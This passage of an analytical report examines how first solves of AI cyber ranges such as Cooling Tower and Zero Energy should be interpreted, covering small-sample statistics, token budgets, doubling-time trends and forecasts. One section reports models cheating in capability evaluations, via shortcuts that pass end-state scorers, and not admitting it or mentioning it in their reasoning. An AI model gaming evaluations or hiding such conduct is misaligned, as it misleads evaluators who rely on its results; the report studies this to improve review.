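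Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, measures how easily luck could produce such a difference. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the three completions would be equally likely to fall on any three of the twenty attempts. In 120 of the 1,140 possible combinations, or 10.5 per cent, all three belong to the newer checkpoint. An equally lopsided result in favour of the earlier checkpoint is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.21. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. If the earlier checkpoint had only five attempts, the p-value rises to 0.51.

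These counts alone therefore do not show that the two checkpoints differ, but so few attempts could easily miss a real difference. With ten attempts each and no completions by the earlier checkpoint, the newer one would have needed five to reach significance. If its true completion rate were 30 per cent, it would have a 15 per cent chance of getting that many. With twenty attempts each, the chance of reaching significance would be 76 per cent.

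The earlier checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. By itself, this difference is even weaker evidence (p = 0.37). Across the two ranges, however, the newer checkpoint made nine of the twelve completions. If the checkpoints were equally good on each range, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 7 per cent of the time. The newer checkpoint was therefore probably better, but this conclusion depends on combining the two ranges and on the guess of ten attempts.

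The later failure of Mythos 5 on Cooling Tower could also be due to chance. Even if AISI gave it ten attempts, comparing 0 of 10 with 3 of 10 would again give a p-value of 0.21. Mythos 5 may also really be worse at this range. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the set of tasks, so a reversal on a single range is weak evidence of which model is the better attacker overall.

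### How steady progress can look sudden

The earlier ten-step example can be adapted to Cooling Tower's seven steps. Each step again has the same independent chance of success, and one failure ends the attempt.

| Success at each step | Average steps completed | Attempts that complete all seven | Chance of at least one completion in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 70% | 2.1 | 8% | 58% |
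| 84% | 3.7 | 30% | 97% |
| 95% | 5.7 | 70% | Over 99.9% |

From the second row to the fourth, the average number of steps rises fairly evenly, while the rate of full completion rises from 8 to 30 to 70 per cent. Someone who saw only whether any of ten attempts succeeded would probably have recorded the 50 per cent model as incapable and the 84 per cent model as capable, with no intermediate result.

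Real steps are unlikely to be this uniform, and the published results from The Last Ones allow a rough check. If every step were equally hard, more failed runs would stop early than late, because an agent has to pass the early steps to fail at a later one. The average failed run on a 32-step range would then complete at most 15.5 steps. The earlier Mythos Preview averaged nearly 18 steps in its failed runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, which failed every time, averaged 16. Both averages are above the limit, as one would expect if the first half of the range is easier than the second. This is only weak evidence against equal difficulty, because the averages come from just seven and ten failed runs, respectively, and the check assumes that agents take the steps in order.

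A first solve means something different when the steps are unequally difficult. If six of a range's seven steps are trivial for an agent and it clears the other 30 per cent of the time, it also completes the range 30 per cent of the time. Because only one step is uncertain, success rates do not compound across steps. A rise from no completions to 30 per cent would therefore reflect a real and equally large improvement, but only in the ability that step requires.

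Success at one step can also be correlated with success at the next. An agent may settle on a good plan early in some runs and a hopeless one in others. If the plan alone decided whether a run succeeded, an 84 per cent chance at each step would mean that 84 per cent of runs finish, instead of 30 per cent. Better planning would then directly raise the solve rate.

The seven failed attempts at Cooling Tower could help distinguish these explanations. If each step independently had an 84 per cent chance of success, failed runs would stop in different places and complete 2.3 steps on average. If one hard step caused the failures, they would all stop at that step. If the plan decided the outcome, the transcripts of failed runs should differ from those of completed runs well before the failure.

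There was a similar argument about language models in general. Researchers had called some abilities "emergent" because small models seemed to lack them entirely and larger ones suddenly had them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. In arithmetic, for instance, a long answer counted as wrong if a single digit was wrong. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, scores rose smoothly with model size. When they used larger test sets, small models that had appeared to score zero got a few answers right.

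Jason Wei, one of the researchers who had introduced the term, replied that the strict score is often the one people care about, since an almost correct sum is still wrong. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their general ability to predict text passed a threshold, even under scores that gave partial credit. On that evidence, the choice of score explains some sudden jumps but not all.

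Wei's reply applies to ranges, because an attacker who completes six of the seven steps to a plant's controllers has not disrupted the plant. The graded score is still better for forecasting because it shows early progress. In the seven-step table, the average number of steps completed doubles between the first two rows, while fewer than one attempt in ten succeeds.

### Attempts, models and testing dates

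Even when models improve smoothly, the date of the first solve depends on how hard evaluators look for it. The next table gives the chance that each of six hypothetical successive models makes the first solve. Their true solve rates double with each model, from 1 to 32 per cent.

| Model's true solve rate | 3 attempts per model | 10 attempts per model | 50 attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |
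| 2% | 6% | 17% | 38% |
| 4% | 11% | 25% | 19% |
| 8% | 18% | 28% | 3% |
| 16% | 26% | 18% | Under 1% |
| 32% | 26% | 4% | Under 1% |
| No solve yet | 12% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

With three attempts per model, the chance that at least one model has solved the range reaches 50% only by the fifth model, whereas with fifty attempts per model, a solve has probably happened by the second. If a new model arrives every two months, the extra attempts move the first solve six months earlier, even though the models progress at the same rate.

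Testing many models has a similar effect. If five models each have a true solve rate of 2 per cent and each gets ten attempts, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one completes the range. That model would have a recorded rate of at least 10 per cent, five times its true rate, and would be credited with a first solve although it was no better than the other four. *The Capability Frontier*, a study of 21 language models on 16 benchmarks, corrects for the overestimate that comes from taking the best of several noisy models or runs. It also corrects for the underestimate that comes from testing one model once.

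The date of a first solve also depends on when someone runs the test. If an evaluator tests every six months, a new ability will be three months old on average when it first appears in the results. AISI published range results in three posts within about five weeks in April and May 2026, but its blog lists no post whose title announces a new range result between 23 July and 26 October. During that gap, AISI disclosed an incident in its cyber testing and changed the security of its evaluations, which may have slowed its work. If a model had become able to complete Cooling Tower in August, the public might not have known for months.

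A first solve also cannot happen until the range exists. According to The Jakarta Post, AISI said Zero Energy "was solved the first time we used it". An earlier model's failures only weakly limit how early the ability could have appeared, since ten failures are compatible with a solve rate of up to 31 per cent.

Public records of AI tests are also selective, shaped by reporting rules, revisions and missing results (Long, 2026, *Bayesian Inference and Decision Audits for Public Archives of Frontier AI Evaluations*). In one example Long constructs with 1,000 systems, the same final table fits two different histories, and the times calculated from them differ by a factor of more than three. A list of first solves leaves out even more than a final table, because it drops every model that came second or failed.

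### The token budget and the agent software

A model may fail a task because it runs out of tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on tests that AISI and Irregular ran on separate sets of tasks, found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. In ten attempts, this model would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one solve with the smaller budget and 97 per cent with the larger one.

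The smooth rise is an average over many tasks. According to *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, runs that solve a given task tend to do so within a narrow range of token counts, so the average rises as larger budgets allow more tasks to be solved. A cyber range is a single long task, so its results should look more like a threshold. The results on The Last Ones fit this pattern, since no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator with 200 million tokens to spend would presumably have gotten no solves from ten attempts of 20 million each, but might have gotten one from two attempts of 100 million.

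The token cap can also greatly change a model's success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all twelve runs, but its median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. A cap of 50 million would have cut off at least six of those runs before they succeeded.

Longer attacks need larger token budgets. In its work on computing budgets, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run of each task with the time a skilled person would need. It found that a task that takes a person ten times as long requires roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a longer range tested under an old cap may stay unsolved for reasons unrelated to the agent's skill.

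Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models from the past year, AISI's estimate of the frontier's rate of progress was about 60 per cent higher with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, argues in an essay that a raw score of model ability is good enough when extra spending hardly changes it. When scores rise steeply with spending, the measure has to take spending into account.

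It is uncertain whether a larger token budget would have produced more solves of Cooling Tower. In May AISI expected range performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. But McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer Mythos Preview had levelled off on The Last Ones within that budget, while three of the five models they compared were still improving. AISI's May post plots progress against tokens only for The Last Ones. If the pattern McFadyen and colleagues found also held on Cooling Tower, more tokens would have helped weaker models more than the one that solved it.

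A first solve also depends on the software around the model, which determines what tools the agent has, how it keeps track of a long run and whether it can try again after a mistake. Better software can therefore produce a first solve with a model that is months old. In their inference-scaling study, AISI and Irregular could not say precisely how much of the improvement came from the software and how much from the models.

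Feedback also affects how much repeated attempts help. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to difficult academic questions, scores rose by 25.2 percentage points if the models learned whether each answer was right and by 9.3 points if they did not. In the cyber tests that the study reused, including The Last Ones, AISI told models whether they had completed the task. A real intruder can often see that a pump has stopped, but may have to wait days to learn whether an attempt to ruin a product unnoticed has worked.

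Errors in a range can make the first solve come earlier or later. The router fault in Zero Energy gave agents a better starting position than AISI intended, which could have made the solve come earlier. A fault can also block every agent. AISI once ran a cyber test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. If evaluators repair such a range and the next model completes it, the date of the first solve depends on when they made the repair. Before drawing conclusions from a long run of failures, evaluators should check that a skilled person or a scripted attack can still reach the end. That check is harder for a range like Zero Energy, which has no planted attack route.

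### Why a solve needs transcript review

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI, 2026) describes cheating attempts in all of AISI's cyber capability evaluations. These attempts matter here because an automatic scorer that checks only the end state can count a successful shortcut as a completed attack.

First solves are particularly vulnerable to this error because they happen when genuine completions are still rare. An error that hardly affects an average score can still produce an apparent first solve. If a model has a 1 per cent chance per run of genuinely completing a range and a 1 per cent chance of a false completion, half of all apparent first solves will be false. Once the genuine rate reaches 50 per cent, the same fault accounts for only about 2 per cent of apparent completions.

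Results can depend heavily on how evaluators score cheating. METR estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours when they counted as successes, and 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) when they were excluded. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

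Asking a model whether it cheated cannot replace reviewing its actions. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI says staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, which should include the Cooling Tower runs. It also says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in a result it reported, but warns that its detection methods may become less effective as models improve.

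CAISI built a tool that searches its past evaluation transcripts for cheating. In October 2026, AISI introduced Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation of it against the transcript.

Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a shortcut, because a pass-or-fail score doesn't show how the agent got its result. If the agent found a weakness that the builders of the simulated company had overlooked, the solve should count, since a real intruder would do the same. A result taken from the scoring system or the computers hosting the test shows nothing about the agent's ability to attack a plant. Some cases fall in between, such as the Zero Energy solves, which were genuine attacks from the wrong starting position.

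### What a report of a first solve should state

Evaluators should first report the number of attempts and completions, both for the model that succeeded and for those that failed. They should also report when they decided to stop. If they stop at the first success and divide one completion by the number of attempts, a model with a true success rate of 10 per cent will on average appear to have a rate of 26 per cent. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes software that ends an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. The software requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1 per cent, because the purpose of a test may be to detect a single rare success.

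McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance across a range of budgets, state how they ran the test, and compare model generations at matched budgets. Evaluators should also report the state of the safeguards, as AISI does in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

The May post on Cooling Tower meets some of these requirements.

| What a report should state | AISI's May post on Cooling Tower |
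|---|---|
| Attempts and completions for each model | 3 of 10 for the newer checkpoint; no count for the earlier one |
| Token budget and tokens used in each run | Up to 100 million tokens; no figures for individual runs |
| Exact model version and its date | A "newer checkpoint", with no date |
| Steps completed in each run | Not given |
| Agent software and feedback | Refers to an earlier paper for details of the ranges |
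| Changes or faults in the range since the last test | None mentioned |
| Transcript review and the route taken | Not mentioned, though AISI's July statement covers all its published evaluations |

Few of these details are too sensitive to publish. Listing the step count and token total for each of the ten runs would give an attacker almost nothing useful, but it would let outsiders see whether the seven failed runs stopped at the same obstacle, at different ones, or at the token limit.

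## Trend measurements: whether the pace of progress changed

Measuring the rate of progress requires results from many models over time, so the date of one first solve cannot establish it. AISI had only two ranges when it posted the Cooling Tower result in May 2026, so it left both out of its trend estimate and used a larger set of short security tasks. The two newest models were well above the trend on those tasks, but they solved almost all of them, which makes it hard to tell how far above the trend they were.

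### How AISI estimates a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI estimates time horizons using self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting a weakness. It assigns each exercise the time a security expert would need, having timed experts on more than a third of them and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

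Each model gets at most 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget on the ranges, and only simple agent software. Both limits lower the scores, but AISI accepts this to keep results comparable across models. Without the token cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them.

AISI takes the most capable model at each date and fits an exponential curve, H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then in months, and d is the doubling time. The curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A level shift moves the line up without changing d, while a change of slope means d has changed.

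In November 2025, AISI estimated that the doubling time, d, was 8 months. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology publicised the figure in December in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI's estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared. The shorter doubling time implies that the horizon grows 5.9-fold in a year, rather than 2.8-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends.

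### Whether progress had already sped up by February

The fall in doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 looks like an acceleration, but part of it may come from how AISI measured it. When AISI left out one model at a time, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model explains the fall. The starting date could still matter a good deal. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, got a doubling time of 9.8 months from models since 2019 and 5.7 months from models since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI's May post does not give the period behind its November estimate. If that period began earlier than late 2024, some of the acceleration probably happened around 2024 and not during the winter between the two estimates.

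An estimate from outside AISI also casts doubt on a sudden change that winter. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) reports measuring a doubling time of roughly 5 months in June 2025, five months before AISI estimated 8 months. His figure is rough because he gave models a single attempt at each task, but it suggests that a fast trend was already visible on other tasks.

| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
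|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Five cyber benchmarks | Up to mid-2025 | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Its own short cyber tasks | Not given in the May post | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Its own short cyber tasks | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | 291 cyber tasks | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | The same 291 tasks | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
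| METR's results, as AISI calculates them | Software tasks | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

The sources agree fairly well on doubling times since 2024, but not on the horizons. Peters put the best models of June 2025 at 6 minutes for a 50 per cent success rate. Lyptus put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about three hours for the same rate. Together, these figures would imply a thirtyfold rise in eight months, or a doubling every 1.6 months, which is far faster than either source found within its own data. Most of that apparent speed presumably comes from differences in tasks and test conditions.

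The token budget can have a similar effect. In the Lyptus study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, the extra tokens raised the horizon about as much as ten months of progress would.

### The limits of AISI's tasks

AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap. A horizon estimate depends on seeing where a model begins to fail, and these models hardly failed, so AISI's chart shows very wide uncertainty for both.

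Even a perfect score on six tasks is weak evidence of 80 per cent reliability on similar tasks. A model that could reliably solve only 54 per cent of all such tasks would still solve all six in a random sample about 2.5 per cent of the time. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed few experts on these tasks. If other experts needed half as long, the estimated horizons would be up to twice as long as they should be.

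If AISI's trend passed through Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in late September 2025 and the horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would have reached roughly 40 minutes by early April 2026, when Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview. A true horizon of two hours would put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, and one of eight hours would put it about 17 months ahead. Longer tasks could show which figure is closer.

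The trend in general software skill changed much less. AISI calculates that adding Mythos Preview to METR's results shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. This does not rule out a jump, because one additional model can change a curve fitted to more than a year of results only slightly.

Two models above the trend are more convincing than one, particularly as they come from different developers. But they appeared within weeks of each other, so they provide almost no evidence about the slope after the jump. AISI needed models released several months later, and tasks hard enough to measure them, to estimate that slope.

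### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI approached the same question in June by combining about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Developers choose different tests for different models, so the results have many gaps. To compare models tested on different but overlapping sets of benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated the models' ability and the benchmarks' difficulty together. It then compared each model with a straight-line trend since early 2025 and expressed the difference in months.

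| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 3 | 1 to 5 |

Neither interval includes zero, so both models were probably above the trend. This is better evidence of a jump than a first solve because it draws on many tests, but it is much weaker evidence of the jump's size. The intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months. If the cyber horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a 3-month lead means a horizon 1.6 times the expected length, and a 13-month lead means one 6.8 times the expected length.

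Cooling Tower did not affect Mythos Preview's position on the index, because the index uses the average number of steps for ranges and AISI had not published that figure. Epoch AI did include The Last Ones, because it could read the averages off AISI's chart. According to Epoch AI, every other model failed all 10 of its attempts at Cooling Tower, which supports the earlier guess that the first Mythos Preview checkpoint also had 10 attempts.

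Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from tests of exploit development, the work of turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Cooling Tower is the only benchmark described as industrial, and its result is missing, so a model could be 7 months ahead on this index without being that far ahead at attacking a plant.

### The case that Mythos Preview was overhyped

Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several security benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a catastrophe.

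Epoch AI agrees that the scores were close but gives two reasons why they were misleading. Some comparisons used the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others used the stronger April version, but on tests where both models were near the maximum score. Newer and harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, separated the models clearly. Both tests measure exploit development, so this reply is convincing for that skill.

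The evidence for a change of pace is less convincing for finding unknown flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. The rise may reflect a better model, but it may also reflect more searching, since Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the search. People who search several times as hard may find several times as many flaws with the same model. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, which also suggests a smaller advance.

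The security company XBOW tested the model more directly. The Decoder reports that in XBOW's test, Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer weaknesses than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55 per cent fewer when it could also read the source code. This improvement is harder to attribute to spending alone, although the result comes from XBOW's own test.

The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch does not show whether the pace of progress changed, because real-world damage also depends on attackers, safeguards and defences. Epoch AI thinks wide access to Mythos Preview's abilities would probably force organisations to patch much faster, but that could happen without any acceleration in progress.

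### Level shift or change of slope

After a jump in a model's horizon, it takes a long time to tell a steeper trend from the old one. For example, the horizon might keep doubling every 4.7 months or start doubling every 3 months.

| Months after the jump | Growth at the old rate | Growth at the faster rate | Faster divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 times | 2 times | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2.4 times | 4 times | 1.65 |
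| 12 | 5.9 times | 16 times | 2.7 |
| 18 | 14 times | 64 times | 4.5 |

After six months, the faster trend produces a horizon only 1.65 times as long as the slower trend does. Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview implies a range much wider than that difference, from 1.6 to 6.8 times the expected horizon.

A change in pace is easier to detect from several readings than from one. Suppose evaluators take a reading at the jump and every two months afterwards, each accurate to within a factor of two 95 per cent of the time. Even if they knew the old rate exactly, their chance of detecting the change at the usual level of significance would be 18 per cent after six months, 51 per cent after ten and about 86 per cent after fourteen. In early December 2026, eight months after Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners, the chance would be about one in three. AISI appears not to have published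 a new doubling time since May, but an update made by early December could easily have been inconclusive.

The first evidence after the jump fitted a level shift slightly better than a faster rate of progress. Anthropic placed Mythos 5, released in June, only modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tests. In two months, the horizon would grow by a third at the old rate, which roughly matches a modest gain. It would grow by three fifths at the faster rate, which someone might also call modest. The comparison mainly counts against the idea that every new model would bring a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

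Results on The Last Ones also seemed to level off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, reports that the strongest closed models completed the range in six or seven of ten attempts in the joint UK and US test published in July, hardly more than Mythos Preview's six in May. But those models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps, so the range could show little further progress.

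CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of whole attacks, left more room for scores to rise. Epoch AI collected the first two scores below from Anthropic and confirmed with Irregular that results from different developers were comparable. Irregular published the other two in September.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 29.2% |
| Mythos 5 | June | 36.7% |
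| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 59% |

In July these scores would have looked like a jump followed by slow progress. GPT-6 Astra then raised the best score by 22 points in about three months, compared with 7.5 points in the two months before. This could be a second jump, the start of a faster trend, or an effect of release dates. Developers improve their models continuously but publish them every few months, so steady progress can appear as sudden jumps in the scores. The earlier rate of progress on this test is also unknown, because Google's older Gemini 3 Pro scored zero, and a score of zero doesn't show how far a model was from its first success.

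In December AISI described the Zero Energy solves as showing "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". Whether the advance was faster than the old trend depends on how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. GPT-6 Astra came out five months after Mythos Preview, long enough for about one doubling at the old rate. If Zero Energy would take a person 40 hours, a one-time jump in April followed by progress at the old rate could explain the result. If it would take 200 hours, the horizon would have had to double about every six weeks. Even a rough estimate of the human time for Zero Energy would be useful evidence.

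The tests that can still separate the best models are also running out. Epoch AI counted ExploitBench among the unsaturated benchmarks in June. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 per cent on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Evaluators who move to a harder test need to run some older models on it too, with the same token budget. Otherwise the new results cannot extend the old trend, and evaluators may be unable to tell a change in the pace of progress from an effect of the new test.

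### Forecasts of first solves

AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, as Engadget reports, but two did. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", according to Constantin.

A forecast like this combines a judgement about how fast models will improve with a judgement about how hard the range is. Suppose forecasters believe that a range would take an expert 80 hours, that the best model can handle 20-hour tasks, and that this length doubles every 4.7 months. They should expect a solve in 9.4 months. If it comes after 4.7 months, progress may have been twice as fast as they thought, or the pace may have been exactly as they thought and the range only as hard as a 40-hour task. Both explanations fit the solve date equally well.

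The test conditions can also differ from those the forecasters had in mind. Because of the setup error on Zero Energy, AISI's estimate of the network's difficulty may have been correct only for the network as designed.

The date of the prediction matters too. AISI began building its harder ranges after April and spent five months on Zero Energy, so it can hardly have finished before September, when GPT-6 Astra was released. If AISI made the prediction when it finished, it may have been wrong about a model that already existed. That would be a mistake about current ability and weak evidence about the future pace.

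A series of forecasting misses in the same direction is more informative than a single miss. According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, AISI said that cyber progress in 2026 had outrun its forecasts even though it kept raising them during the year. Forecasters who assume a constant doubling time will keep falling behind if progress is speeding up, but also if they repeatedly overestimate how hard new tasks are for models or revise their forecasts too cautiously. Repeated misses therefore make it more likely that the doubling time has changed, but they don't establish it.

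Forecasts of scores on an existing test avoid much of this problem, because earlier models have already shown how hard the test is. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, cites an early 2025 forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test. Researchers extended the trend and predicted that the best score would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent by early 2026, which the Forum says was largely right. It concludes that the latest models are in line with long-term trends rather than a sudden jump. This result supports trend forecasts on familiar tests, but it is weak evidence against a jump in hacking ability that spring. The forecast ended in early 2026, before Mythos Preview came out in April, and it concerned programming, where even METR's results moved little when AISI added Mythos Preview.

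Evaluators can also rate a new test's difficulty before they run it. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains how Irregular does this for FrontierCyber, its test on real systems. Irregular rates each challenge on factors such as the strength of the defences, the number of steps an attack needs and how thoroughly people have already searched the system for flaws. It then compares the ratings with the models' results. GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones, so the ratings put those two groups in the wrong order, unless chance explains the difference. Errors of this size would be enough to shift the expected date of a first solve by months.

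AISI's May post does not compare the Cooling Tower solve with any forecast, so it is unclear whether the solve came earlier than expected. For the next industrial range, forecasters could give a probability for each possible date of a first solve and state the number of attempts and token budget they assume. Without probabilities, a prediction that no 2026 model will solve the range could reflect 60 per cent confidence or 95 per cent. Forecasters who are 60 per cent confident should expect to be wrong two times in five, even if they have judged the range and the pace of progress correctly.
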